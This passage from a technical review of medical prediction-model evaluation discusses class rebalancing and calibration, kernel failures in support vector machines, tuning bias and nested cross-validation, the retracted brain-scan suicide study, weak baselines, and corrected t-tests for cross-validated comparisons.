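The derivation assumes that rebalancing changes the number of patients in each class but not the distribution of features within a class. Random undersampling and random oversampling satisfy this assumption on average, but SMOTE does not, because its artificial patients have a different distribution from the real ones.

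### The dispute over rebalancing

Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested this on 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour in or near an ovary. About 20% of the tumours were malignant. They trained logistic regression models on four-fifths of the women and tested them on the rest. The models used age, tumour size and the number of small growths inside the tumour. The calibration intercept in the table measures whether predicted risks are too high or too low on average. It should be 0, and a negative value means the model overestimates risk.

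| Training data | Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 31% | 96% | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| Original | 19.2% | 71% | 76% | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| Random undersampling | 50% | 71% | 74% | 0.79 | −1.50 |
| Random oversampling | 50% | 70% | 77% | 0.80 | −1.37 |
| SMOTE | 50% | 69% | 78% | 0.79 | −1.32 |

Rebalancing more than doubles the sensitivity at a cut-off of 50%. Lowering the cut-off instead to 19.2%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, has almost the same effect and keeps the predicted risks accurate. The size of the distortion also fits the derivation. Balancing these data should multiply the odds by 4.2, which corresponds to an intercept of −1.44. The three measured intercepts lie on either side of this value.

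The distortion matters when doctors act on the predicted risks. If they operate at a predicted risk of 30%, a rebalanced model will lead them to operate on women whose true risk is about 9%. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured the consequences with net benefit, which subtracts the harm of unnecessary treatments from the benefit of necessary ones. At a cut-off of *t*, each false positive cancels *t*/(1 − *t*) of a true positive. For cut-offs of 30% and above, the rebalanced models had a negative net benefit, so treating nobody would have been better than following them.

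More complex models than logistic regression might respond differently to rebalancing. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* by combining six algorithms with four ways of rebalancing on 18 kinds of simulated dataset. When the data were unbalanced, rebalancing almost always made the models overestimate risk. The exception was a random forest (an average over many decision trees) with random oversampling, which often stayed well calibrated in the simulations but not on real intensive-care data.

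The effect on AUC depended on the algorithm. When only 2% of patients had the event, all four methods raised the AUC of random forests and support vector machines but lowered that of XGBoost, which builds trees in sequence. On the intensive-care data, only the support vector machine improved, and only slightly. A random forest trained on the original data had the best AUC there.

Andersen and colleagues ran the most extensive test on real patients. They retrained models on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients in total, changing only the class balance of the training data. The typical change in AUC was −0.002 for random oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling (which could be chance) and −0.01 for SMOTE, while the Brier score worsened by 0.029 to 0.080. The expected shift appeared again in the diabetes data, where undersampling moved the calibration intercept of an XGBoost model from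 −0.20 to −3.42. This change of 3.22 is close to the 3.18 that the formula predicts for a prevalence of 4%. SMOTE moved the intercept by only half as much.

Undersampling clearly improved one AUC, raising it from 0.88 to 0.91 for low blood sugar in intensive care, but PR-AUC fell from 0.22 to 0.19 and the Brier score rose from 0.016 to 0.118. The comparison for deaths from heart disease may lack an unbalanced baseline, because the logistic regression trained on the "original" data already had an intercept of −3.30, about what balancing would produce at that prevalence. The study tested only 1:1 balancing, and milder ratios might do less harm.

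The other side of the dispute relies on classification measures. In *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance problem (IRCIP)*, Welvaars, Oosterhoff and colleagues (2023) predicted which of 7,570 urology patients would return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. About 10% did. ADASYN, a method related to SMOTE, raised a random forest's AUC from 0.82 to 0.96, its recall from 8% to 91% and its precision from 67% to 88%. Welvaars and colleagues acknowledge that the rebalanced models overestimated risk, but argue that the models can still be useful if doctors only need to separate high-risk from low-risk patients.

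That argument is sound in principle, because separating patients requires a good ranking, not accurate risk estimates. The figures are less convincing, because the cross-validation test folds probably contained artificial patients. Welvaars and colleagues set aside a test set and resampled only the training data, but they describe scoring each resampled dataset by cross-validation.

The results for undersampling, which adds no synthetic patients, suggest the same conclusion. With undersampling, the random forest had an AUC of 0.83, a recall of 73% and a precision of 74%. If 10% of the scored patients had been readmitted, that precision would require a specificity of about 97%, which is hard to reconcile with an AUC of 0.83. If half had been readmitted, a specificity of 74% would be enough. The scores therefore seem to describe a balanced population, unlike the patients of any real hospital.

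Stronger support comes from a 2019 benchmark by György Kovács, which Intharah and colleagues summarise. It covered 85 oversampling methods and 104 datasets, and SMOTE raised the mean AUC for all four types of model, for example from 0.812 to 0.881 for a decision tree. The benchmark did not include strong methods such as random forests, class weights or an adjusted cut-off. Intharah and colleagues ran their own comparison, with 106 datasets and six types of model, and counted how often SMOTE did better than no rebalancing:

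| Measure | SMOTE better |
|---|---|
| G-mean (square root of sensitivity × specificity) | 83.5% |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 61.8% |
| AUC | 49.7% |
| PR-AUC | 34.3% |

SMOTE's advantage appears mostly in measures that depend on the cut-off. With random forests and gradient boosting (the family that includes XGBoost), choosing a better cut-off on the training data beat SMOTE even on G-mean, by about 0.04. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from comparing models trained on rebalanced and original data at a cut-off of 50%, which is unsuited to rare diseases and to the harms involved. Rebalancing may still give a real benefit to weak or poorly suited algorithms. For strong models on ordinary tables of patient data, the evidence favours leaving the data alone and adjusting the cut-off.

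### Repairing the risks afterwards

Sometimes there is a good reason to balance the training data. Researchers may have recruited equal numbers of patients and controls, or undersampled millions of records to save computing time. The prevalence correction is then the natural fix. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues tested such a correction for random under- and oversampling in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, using simulations and data from a large stroke trial. It generally made calibration much better and left the AUC unchanged.

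The formula is unreliable for SMOTE. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, applied the formula to gradient boosting models on five public datasets. It did not reduce the average gap between predicted and observed risk, which was 0.090 after SMOTE and 0.096 after the correction. Recalibration reduced the gap to 0.026 by fitting a curve that translates the model's outputs into observed frequencies. The curve is fitted on patients kept out of training, with the classes at their natural prevalence.

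Liu is also more lenient towards SMOTE than the clinical studies. Averaged over two types of model, SMOTE increased the gap only from 0.052 to 0.061 and raised the AUC from 0.850 to 0.867, and Liu considers the larger gap acceptable for that gain. However, after recalibration the AUC was 0.848 or lower, partly because recalibration left fewer patients for training. In this comparison, SMOTE therefore had no benefit for anyone who needs both accurate risks and a good ranking.

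Undersampling did far more damage, with a gap of 0.186. On a dataset with 70 healthy cases for every sick one, the gap reached 0.395, mainly because only about 50 cases were left to train on. No formula can restore the discarded information. Carriero and colleagues tried recalibrating by shifting all risks by a constant on the log-odds scale, which corrected the average but left many risks too extreme.

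The prevalence correction also applies when a hospital adopts a model from a place where the disease was more common, as long as sick patients are similar in both places and healthy patients are too. This condition often fails, for instance when a specialist centre sees more advanced cases. A reader needs both prevalences to use the formula. Under TRIPOD+AI, researchers who rebalanced their data should explain why and how, and report any recalibration that followed.

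## Tuning a model without fitting it to the test data

Training sets a model's parameters, but people or search programs choose the type of model, its hyperparameters, when to stop training and where to put the classification cut-off. A bad choice can leave a model unable to recognise one of the classes. Trying too many settings causes a different error, because the one that scores best on a group of patients may suit those patients only by luck.

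### A setting that hides one class

Han demonstrated the first error in 2015 with support vector machines, which classify each new sample by comparing it with the training samples. A formula called the kernel calculates how similar the new sample is to each training sample. The classifier multiplies these similarities by weights learned in training, sums the results and adds a constant. The sign of the total determines which of the two classes the sample is assigned to.

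The Gaussian kernel computes the similarity of two samples as:

similarity = exp(−*d*² / 2σ²)

Here *d*² is the squared distance, the sum of squared differences over all genes, and σ is a hyperparameter called the width. Identical samples have a similarity of 1. The similarity falls towards 0 as the distance grows, and falls faster if the width is small.

Han set the kernel width to 1. One of his datasets had 475 kidney tumours and 68 normal samples, with 20,531 gene measurements each. The squared distance between any two samples was above 100, so their similarity was below e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²². The kernel matrix, which lists the similarities between all pairs, was therefore practically the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and values close to 0 everywhere else.

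With such a matrix, a classifier can fit its training samples but can't tell new ones apart, because the similarities add nothing to the total and only the constant remains. In the least-squares version that Han used, the constant then equals the difference between the class sizes divided by the number of training samples, or about (475 − 68) / 543 = 0.75 for the kidney data. Because this is positive, the classifier labelled every new sample a tumour. Its accuracy was 87.48%, the share of tumours in the data, with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

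Han attributes the large distances to laboratory methods that amplify genetic material exponentially. But he standardised the data before training, so the number of genes is a simpler explanation. Even if two standardised samples differ by only 0.1 on each of 20,531 genes, their squared distance is about 205.

The table shows his results for the kidney data under fivefold cross-validation. The last row uses a remedy that he proposed.

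| Kernel | Accuracy | Sensitivity (tumours) | Specificity (normal samples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, width 1 | 87.48% | 100% | 0% |
| Gaussian, wider | 87.48% | 100% | 0% |
| Quadratic | 87.47% | 94.47% | 17.47% |
| Linear | 90.23% | 96.84% | 44.07% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 53.39% | 54.32% | 46.92% |
| Linear, with Han's remedy | 99.81% | 99.79% | 100% |

Han calls the Gaussian result "overfitting bias". The linear kernel multiplies two samples gene by gene and adds up the products. He says it shows "label skewness bias", a preference for the larger class caused by unequal class sizes. He considers this the hardest type to notice, because an accuracy of 90% looks normal. But always answering "tumour" would reach 87%, and the model missed more than half of the normal samples. His third type, "underfitting bias", occurs when a kernel suits the data so poorly that the classifier does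 little better than guessing, as with the multilayer perceptron kernel.

Han's explanation of label skewness is partly convincing. The constant was between 0.73 and 0.76 in the five kidney folds, which biased the classification of every new sample towards "tumour". Han also counted 256 positive and 178 negative weights in one fold and took the sign of each weight as the class of its sample. That cannot be right, because the whole dataset contains only 68 normal samples.

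The problem was worse in a set of brain tumours with 516 samples of one grade and 18 of another. A support vector machine with a linear kernel had an accuracy of 95.87%, slightly lower than it would have had by always predicting the more common grade, and classified only 12% of the rarer grade correctly. A small neural network classified none of the rarer grade correctly, so the problem is not confined to support vector machines.

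### Checking the kernel matrix

Han also tried a wider Gaussian kernel, with σ² set to roughly the average squared distance between training samples, so that a typical pair has a similarity of about 0.6. On a liver cancer dataset with 78 cancers and 72 healthy samples, accuracy rose from 52% to 90%. On a breast cancer dataset, the classifier recognised 40% of the rarer type, up from 0%, but its accuracy hardly changed. The kidney results did not change.

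He concluded that adjusting the width may not be a good remedy, but he tried only one other width. He also kept the penalty for training errors at 1 throughout, arguing that results from searching for the best penalty might not generalise. Because the best width depends on the penalty, his experiments with fixed settings don't show what a properly tuned support vector machine could achieve.

An analyst can look for such failures before running any test:

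1. Compute the similarities between the training samples and ignore the diagonal.
2. If nearly all of them are 0, increase the width. If they are nearly all equal, reduce the width or change the kernel. In either case, the classifier will give every new sample almost the same total.
3. Count how many samples the model assigns to each class in cross-validation, and compare its accuracy with the share of the larger class.

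The last step is necessary because a matrix can look normal even when the classifier neglects the smaller class, as happened with Han's linear kernel matrices. This step works for any type of model and would have exposed most of the failures in the table.

It also casts doubt on Han's account of underfitting. He describes the multilayer perceptron matrix as all ones. Such a matrix would put all new samples in the same class, giving a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0% or the reverse, but the measured values were 54% and 47%. The formula turns large positive products into 1 and large negative products into −1, so the matrix the classifier used probably contained both 1s and −1s.

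### Han's remedy

Han's remedy is to clean the data with derivative component analysis before passing them to a linear support vector machine. The method splits each sample's measurements into coarse and fine patterns, keeps only the dominant component of the finest patterns, and reconstructs the measurements. Accuracy rose to 97.78% for breast cancer, 99.33% for liver cancer and 99.81% for kidney cancer, and was above 99.5% on two brain tumour datasets. The breast cancer result corresponds to one error in 47 samples, only 13 of which were of the rarer type.

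These scores are valid only if Han derived the components from the training samples alone in each fold. The paper does not state that he did. Its published steps process a whole table of samples at once and include no rule for adding a new sample, although a hospital would need such a rule for its next patient.

The scores may still be correct. The cleaning step does not use the labels, so including test samples would usually do less harm than choosing genes on the full dataset. Shuffling the labels would not show whether the scores are inflated, because a step that ignores labels cannot favour the shuffled ones. A direct check would be to repeat the cleaning within each training fold and see whether the scores drop.

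An error in a procedure recurs wherever someone uses the procedure, so good results on several kinds of data, split in different ways, do not establish Han's claim that overfitting is almost impossible. In the simulation Simon described, choosing genes before cross-validation gave perfect scores in 90% of datasets of random numbers. Han also repeated the random split of the brain tumour data 500 times, but this does not help if he cleaned all the samples together beforehand.

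As further support, he plots the three best genes or proteins, which separate the classes. He appears to have picked these three with a statistical test on all the samples, so the separation is partly due to how he chose them. In the same paper, an ordinary linear kernel reached 98% on the breast cancer data when he used only the 200 top-ranked genes. This is as good as the remedy's score, but he apparently selected the genes before cross-validation, so it may be mostly leakage.

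### The best of many useless models

A developer who tests many settings on the same patients and reports the best score will overestimate the model, even if the developer runs each test correctly. Suppose a model guesses at random on 50 patients, half of them sick. Its accuracy will average 50%, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/50), or 7.1 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 20 such models should score about 63%. The table gives the expected best accuracy for other numbers.

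| Useless models tried | 50 test patients | 500 test patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 63% | 54% |
| 100 | 68% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 57% |

Real models trained on the same data make similar errors, so the gain in score from choosing the best one is smaller than it would be if their scores were independent. Testing on more patients also reduces this gain.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured how biased the cross-validated error of two common classifiers becomes when it is also used to choose their settings. They generated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 40 samples split equally between two classes and 6,000 random gene values per sample. Because the classes did not differ, the true error rate was 50%. For each dataset, they tried a range of settings and recorded the lowest cross-validated error.

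The average estimated error was 37.8% for shrunken centroids and 41.7% for a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel. For the support vector machine, the researchers had chosen the genes separately in each fold, which avoided the error described in the section on leakage, so the underestimate came entirely from choosing the settings. For both classifiers, the estimate was more than 20 percentage points too low in over a fifth of the datasets.

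Varma and Simon also give a simple argument for why this happens with any method of testing. Suppose *K* settings are equally good, and each estimated error is as likely to be below the true error as above it. If the estimates are independent, the probability that at least one is below the true error is 1 − (1/2)^*K*, which is already 97% with five settings.

The search can also make the model worse. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, credits Cawley and Talbot (2010) with showing that a search can overfit the criterion used to choose a model. It may choose a setting that suits accidental patterns in the validation data over the one that would work best on new patients. The final model then has a higher true error, which a test on data kept out of the search will reveal but not reduce.

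### Seeds, stopping points and cut-offs

Some choices can fit a model to the test data even though they do not look like tuning, such as the choice of random seed. The seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as a neural network's starting values. If a team trains a network with 20 seeds and reports the one that does best on the test patients, it has used those patients to choose among 20 models. It should report the average and spread over all the seeds, or choose the seed on separate validation patients.

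When to stop training is another such choice. A network changes with each round of training, so testing it after every round and reporting the best result means using the test data to choose among many versions. The result reported for the 2022 metabolic-pathway model was the best of 200 rounds. Consecutive versions of a network are similar, so this has a smaller effect than choosing among 200 independent models, but the test data still influence the result. The stopping point should be chosen using results from validation patients.

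Choosing the cut-off on the test patients inflates the accuracy, sensitivity and specificity, though not the AUC. For a useless model tested on 25 sick and 25 healthy patients, the best cut-off gives 58% accuracy on average. This can happen with a single model, because its scores can divide 50 patients in up to 51 ways. Basing the cut-off on the medical harms of false positives and false negatives avoids the problem, since the analyst can set it before seeing any test results.

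### Nested cross-validation

Developers with plenty of data can tune a model on one group of patients and test it once on another. If they have few patients, they can use nested cross-validation, which runs one cross-validation inside another. They use the inner one to choose the settings and the outer one to estimate how well the chosen model works. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* credits Stone, one of the inventors of cross-validation, with first separating these two uses.

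With five outer and five inner folds, the procedure is:

1. List in advance every option to be compared, including types of model, ways of choosing features, hyperparameters, stopping rules and cut-offs.
2. Divide the patients into five outer folds, keeping all records of one person together. Set one fold aside.
3. Divide the remaining patients into five inner folds. For each option, train on four of them, score on the fifth, and repeat until each inner fold has been used for scoring.
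4. Choose the option with the best average score and retrain it on all the patients outside the set-aside fold.
5. Score this model once on the set-aside fold.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other four outer folds and average the five scores. This is the result to report.
7. To get the model for clinical use, run the search in steps 3 and 4 on all the patients.

The selected settings may differ between outer folds, just as the selected genes may. Large differences are still worth reporting, because they suggest that there is too little data to show which settings are best.

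Varma and Simon tested nested cross-validation on the same kind of data. With support vector machines and ten genes that really differed between the classes, the nested estimate of the error averaged 35.3%, and the true error was 32.0%. A small overestimate is normal because each outer model is trained on fewer samples than the final model.

For shrunken centroids on random data, the nested cross-validation estimate of the error averaged 54.2%, although the true error was 50%. Varma and Simon attribute the difference to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but the true error on random data is 50% with any number of samples. A likelier cause is that they left out one sample at a time in the outer loop. The left-out sample's class then has 19 training samples and the other class has 20, which tilts the prediction towards the wrong class. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*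 (2024) describes this kind of error and reports that nesting does not remove it. Leaving out equal numbers of samples from both classes removes it.

The main drawback is computing time. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) explains that the inner searches require one training run for each combination of outer fold, inner fold and option. With five outer folds, five inner folds and 100 options, this makes 2,500 runs. Retraining the five selected models and building the final model adds 506. An example in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) uses only two inner folds. This would reduce the 2,500 runs to 1,000, but each inner model would learn from half of the available patients.

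Whether nested cross-validation is worthwhile depends on the purpose. *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018) argues that developers who only want to pick a classifier can usually do without it, because their ranking can be right even if all the scores are somewhat too high. But the chosen classifier still needs an independent test before anyone publishes an estimate of its performance. The overestimate may also be negligible if developers compare only a few stable models, according to *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a study of models that predict the properties of chemicals.

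*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) compared many modelling procedures for each of hundreds of life outcomes. It used five outer and five inner cross-validation folds to avoid the winner's curse, the tendency of the procedure selected as best to look better than it is.

Nested cross-validation cannot correct wrong labels, unrepresentative patients or an outer split that puts the same person on both sides, as *Model validation in machine learning* points out. It also accounts only for choices made inside the loop. A team that keeps adding options and rerunning everything until the outer score improves is tuning on the outer folds. Readers should therefore look for the number of options tried and any sign that the researchers fixed the list beforehand, such as a registered protocol.

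### A brain-scan test for suicidal thoughts

In 2017, Marcel Just and colleagues reported that brain scans could identify young adults who had suicidal thoughts. The 34 participants, half with suicidal thoughts and half healthy, were scanned while thinking about 30 words, including "death" and "carefree". The classifier was right for 31 participants, or 91%. As mentioned earlier, this study used the test patients' data to choose the model's inputs.

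The classifier used only six of the words and five brain regions. The researchers chose the words one at a time, starting with the one that best separated the groups and then adding whichever helped most, until another word lowered the accuracy. They chose the regions in a similar way. They then tested the classifier by leaving out one person at a time, but each person left out had already influenced the choice of words and regions.

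A search like this compares 189 sets of words (30 + 29 + 28 and so on down to 24, counting the last step, which brought no gain). If 189 independent models were no better than chance, the best of them would score about 73% on average with 34 people. A stepwise search can score even higher by chance, because each step builds on the best-scoring set so far. The search for brain regions added more opportunities for a lucky result.

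A letter to the journal in 2018 suggested that Just and his colleagues had arrived at the classifier by trial and error. In their reply, they denied this and said they had fixed the type of classifier and the analysis settings in advance, based on earlier studies, but acknowledged that they had determined the most discriminating words afterwards.

Dukart et al. (2021) re-ran the published code and changed six of its settings one at a time, including the starting number of brain locations, the exclusion of the back of the brain, and the manual copying of a cluster of brain locations for one healthy participant. The original value of every setting gave the best accuracy, and even small changes often lowered it considerably.

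That result is consistent with the authors' denial, even though it looks like evidence of a hidden search. If they chose the words and regions that scored best under settings fixed in advance, changing any of those settings would probably worsen the fit. Either way, the classifier was fitted to these 34 people. With so few participants, the result was also imprecise, and Dukart's team put the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy at about 20%.

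Just's team supported the classifier with two further tests. In one, they trained it on about half of the participants and tested it on the others, and it was still 76% accurate. But they seem to have kept the words and regions they had chosen using data from all the participants, so the test participants were still not new to the model.

The other test used 21 people with suicidal thoughts whom the researchers had excluded from the main analysis because of poor scan quality. The classifier recognised 17 of them, and the reported accuracy was 87%. However, the researchers used the same 17 healthy people as before for comparison. As Dukart's team pointed out, they did not test the classifier on the 24 healthy people they had excluded, most of them also for poor scan quality. Without that test, nobody can tell whether the classifier recognised suicidal thoughts or just labelled people with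 poor scans as having them.

Timothy Verstynen, a psychologist at Just's own university, and Konrad Kording also challenged the paper. Their re-analysis found no predictive power once they had removed the error. According to Retraction Watch's *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans* (2023), Verstynen was looking for an example for his data science students in 2020 when he noticed an inconsistency in how the paper described the choice of features. He wrote to the authors that April, and he and Kording submitted a critique to the journal that summer.

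The authors defended the study against Dukart's criticism in 2021 but acknowledged that the sample was small. They changed their position when they revised their reply to Verstynen and Kording. According to the retraction notice of April 2023, the method overestimated the accuracy because "the features of the classifier were tuned to that particular dataset". The authors said they would test the approach again on new data.

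Simon Eickhoff, a co-author of Dukart's critique, saw no fundamental difference between the two sets of objections and would have preferred to keep the article online alongside them. The critics could examine the method in detail only because Just's team had shared its code and some of its data. Verstynen doubts that a journal would accept the paper today, but told Retraction Watch that many studies from the same period probably have similar problems.

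## Judging whether one model is better than another

A medical model can pass all the earlier checks and still be useless because something simpler works equally well. Papers therefore usually claim that a new model or biomarker (a measurable sign of disease, such as a protein in the blood) outperforms an existing one. The value of that claim depends on what the new one is compared with and whether the difference is larger than expected by chance.

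### Age, sex and existing risk scores

The simplest baseline is a model that uses only age and sex, and it can be hard to outperform. Suppose the people who develop a disease are on average eight years older than those who do not, and ages in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of eight years. Age alone then has an AUC of 0.76, so a blood test with an AUC of 0.78 may reflect little besides age. To find out, researchers need to score three models on the same patients: one with age and sex, one with the new measurements, and one with both. The third model's gain over the first shows how much the new measurements add. The corresponding gain was small for the covid-19 recordings.

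Ellis and Patel, in *Bias in Machine Learning Associated With Weak Baselines, Data Leakage*, made this comparison for all 607 disease outcomes defined in the UK Biobank, a large collection of health data from British volunteers. For most outcomes, a model that used only age, sex and education came within 10% of the mean AUC of a model that also used blood proteins. A 10% relative gain is not negligible, since it would lift an AUC of 0.70 to 0.77. Ellis and Patel call the simple models competitive because they compare the gap with how much scores vary between cross-validation folds. This favours the simple models, because a fold with difficult patients lowers the scores of both models, so the difference between them usually varies less than the scores themselves.

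The next comparison is with the risk score that doctors already use. When Ellis and Patel compared proteins with standard calculators of the ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke, the proteins added less than 5% to the mean AUC.

A model trained and tested within one group of volunteers also has an advantage over a score designed for a wider population. *Clinical subgroup-stratified plasma proteomic signatures improve risk prediction for myocardial infarction* presents a protein model that follows the structure of SCORE2, a European heart-risk score. Its developers tested it only on held-out UK Biobank participants, who are mostly white British and generally at low risk. Refitting the older score on the new model's training data makes the comparison fairer.

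Leakage can also determine which model appears better, because it rarely raises both models' scores equally. If a team uses the full dataset to choose the best of several thousand proteins, the protein model's score rises, but the score of a model with only age and sex stays the same. In Ellis and Patel's experiments, leakage raised the mean AUC by 5 to 30%, so it could account for the whole apparent advantage of the proteins in most diseases. Their example of a leak is normalising the data before splitting them, which usually has a minor effect, so the largest increases probably had other causes. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) separates the causes by pairing each leaky run with a clean one on the same split.

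### Randomly chosen features

Many studies claim to have found the particular proteins that matter for a disease. A fair test of such a claim is to compare how well those proteins and a random set of the same size predict the disease. Ellis, Airaud and Patel (2024), in *Random feature baselines provide distributional performance and feature selection benchmarks*, ran this test on two published sets of proteins, one for dementia and one for hip fracture, and found that random sets predicted the diagnoses about as well as the published ones.

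When the test was extended to all 607 outcomes, models with five random proteins had a higher mean AUC than models with all 2,923 proteins for 114 of the outcomes. This probably reflects weaknesses in the large models more than the predictive value of the five proteins. When few people have a disease, a model with thousands of inputs can easily fit accidental patterns. Random proteins can also predict disease because many proteins in the blood vary together and change with age.

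To run the test, an analyst draws perhaps 1,000 random sets of proteins, trains a model on each, and checks where the chosen set's score ranks among theirs. If the chosen set beats only 600 of them, there is no reason to think that its proteins are special, even if their AUC is high. They may still be useful for prediction, because a model does not need unique features to predict well.

### A competitor tuned with equal effort

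Researchers often spend weeks tuning their own model but run the older one with its default settings. Nested cross-validation removes the luck that comes from trying many settings, but it does not make up for leaving the older model untuned. Both models need a comparable hyperparameter search, with the same training patients, a similar number of options and, where possible, the same inputs. *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models* (Williams, 2026) assumes that researchers have optimised the hyperparameters of every method.

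An example in the same review shows that omitting one small step, calibration, can change the result of a comparison. Williams compared four classifiers that judged from video whether a laboratory mouse was visible, scoring each by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. Logistic regression beat a support vector machine with a *p*-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹. But the raw outputs of a support vector machine are not calibrated probabilities. After Williams recalibrated all four classifiers in the same way, the data no longer showed whether logistic regression was better than any of the others or practically equal to them.

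### Why cross-validation folds are not independent

Suppose a team compares two models by tenfold cross-validation and subtracts one model's score from the other's in each fold. An ordinary paired t-test divides the mean of the ten differences by its standard error, *S*/√10, where *S* is the standard deviation of the differences. This formula is correct for ten separate experiments.

Results from the ten folds of a cross-validation are not independent, because any two training sets share eight-ninths of their patients and each test fold is part of the training data for the other nine. If the dataset happens to contain some unusual patients whose data suit model A, they can improve A's results in nearly every fold. The ten differences between the models then vary less than they would across ten new groups of patients.

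Let σ² be the true variance of a difference, ρ the correlation between any two differences, and *J* their number. Then:

- true variance of the mean difference = σ²(1 − ρ)/*J* + σ²ρ
- what the t-test estimates, on average = σ²(1 − ρ)/*J*

The t-test leaves out σ²ρ, the part of the variation that all folds share. More folds or repetitions shrink the first term but not this one. If ρ is 0.1 and the differences are normally distributed, a t-test meant to have a 5% false-positive rate has a rate of 15% with ten differences and 74% with 300.

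In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the error on real data. They drew samples from four large datasets on handwritten digits, brain scans, forest cover and metabolic pathways. They made two copies of each sample and independently shuffled the same share of labels in each. Then they trained the same algorithm on both copies and tested both models on the original labels. Neither model could be better on average, so every significant difference was a false positive. They did this in 420 scenarios with different sample sizes, amounts of shuffling and tuning methods.

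| Data | Test | False positives, one round of tenfold cross-validation | False positives, 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four datasets | Paired t-test, one value per fold | 19% | 77% |
| Metabolic pathways | Paired t-test, one value per fold | 24% | 81% |
| Metabolic pathways | Paired t-test, one value per sample | 38% | 84% |
| Forest cover | Paired t-test, one value per fold | 13% | 72% |
| Forest cover | DeLong's test, one value per sample | 21% | 77% |

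Two equally good models almost always differ slightly on any particular set of patients. When cross-validation is repeated, the t-test treats each repetition as new evidence for that difference, and with enough repetitions its false-positive rate approached 100%. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences instead of the differences themselves, did no better. Repeating cross-validation is still worthwhile because it makes the estimated performance more stable. DeLong's test is a common way to compare two AUCs.

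### How common the error is

Zeng and colleagues also searched journals with an impact factor of at least 15 for studies from June 2020 to June 2025 that used cross-validation to compare models. They found 1,875 studies, and in 54% of them they could not identify any statistical test or confidence interval for the comparison. Only 210 studies described a test on fold results clearly enough to assess, and 204 of those (97%) used one that assumes independent folds. The rate was similar regardless of the journal's statistics policies and whether the researchers had shared data and code. Several members of Zeng's team had made the same mistake in earlier papers.

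The 97% applies to the 210 studies, not to all 1,875. The error affects the *p*-values and confidence intervals but not the estimated performance. A large difference may remain significant under a valid test, so the figure does not mean that 97% of the findings are false.

### The corrected t-test

Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a simple correction. If each round trains on *n*₁ patients and tests on *n*₂, the statistic is:

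*t* = mean difference / √((1/*J* + *n*₂/*n*₁) × *S*²)

The only change is the added term *n*₂/*n*₁. As the two variances above show, the t-test underestimates the true variance by σ²ρ on average. Because *S*² is on average σ²(1 − ρ), this shortfall can be estimated as *S*² × ρ/(1 − ρ). Nadeau and Bengio assumed that ρ equals the share of patients in the test set, *n*₂/(*n*₁ + *n*₂), which turns ρ/(1 − ρ) into *n*₂/*n*₁.

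Suppose a team has 500 patients and uses tenfold cross-validation, so *n*₁ is 450 and *n*₂ is 50. The new model's AUC exceeds the old one's by these amounts in the ten folds:

0.03, 0.01, 0.02, −0.01, 0.04, 0.00, 0.02, 0.03, −0.01, 0.02

The mean is 0.015 and *S* is 0.0172.

| | Ordinary t-test | Corrected t-test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.0172 × √(1/10) = 0.0054 | 0.0172 × √(1/10 + 1/9) = 0.0079 |
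| *t* | 2.76 | 1.90 |
| *p*-value (9 degrees of freedom) | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.003 to 0.027 | −0.003 to 0.033 |

After the correction, the apparent improvement is no longer significant. Readers can apply the same correction to a published result. For one round of tenfold cross-validation, they multiply the ordinary *t* by 0.69, so the ordinary *p*-value has to be below roughly 0.01 for the corrected one to be below 0.05.

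The corrected test's main weakness is the correlation it assumes, which would be right if a model's error on a patient depended only on that patient and the number of training patients, not on who the training patients were. Nadeau and Bengio themselves called this assumption naive. In Zeng and colleagues' main simulations, the corrected test produced clearly too many false positives in 19% of scenarios with repeated fivefold cross-validation and in 44% with repeated tenfold cross-validation. In a second kind of simulation, its false positive rate stayed within the 5% limit.

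The corrected test can also be manipulated. If the team in the example ran 30 rounds and got 300 differences with the same mean and spread, the ordinary *t* would be 15. The corrected *t* would rise only to 2.6, but that still gives a *p*-value of 0.01. In *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models*, Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues (2025) tested this on brain-scan data. They shifted a trained model in two opposite directions to create two models, neither with a built-in advantage. Even with the corrected test, significant differences were most frequent when they combined many folds with many repetitions. Not all of these were false positives, because the shift was the same in every fold of a run and could have made one model slightly better.

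Their comparison of five ordinary classifiers does not have this problem. They tested every pair with four statistical tests and 25 combinations of folds and repetitions. On the largest dataset, scans of 11,725 children, no pair differed significantly in all 100 analyses, but nearly every pair did in at least one. Researchers who choose the analysis after seeing the results can therefore often get a significant difference if they want one, so they should fix the numbers of folds and repetitions beforehand.

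### The SHARP test

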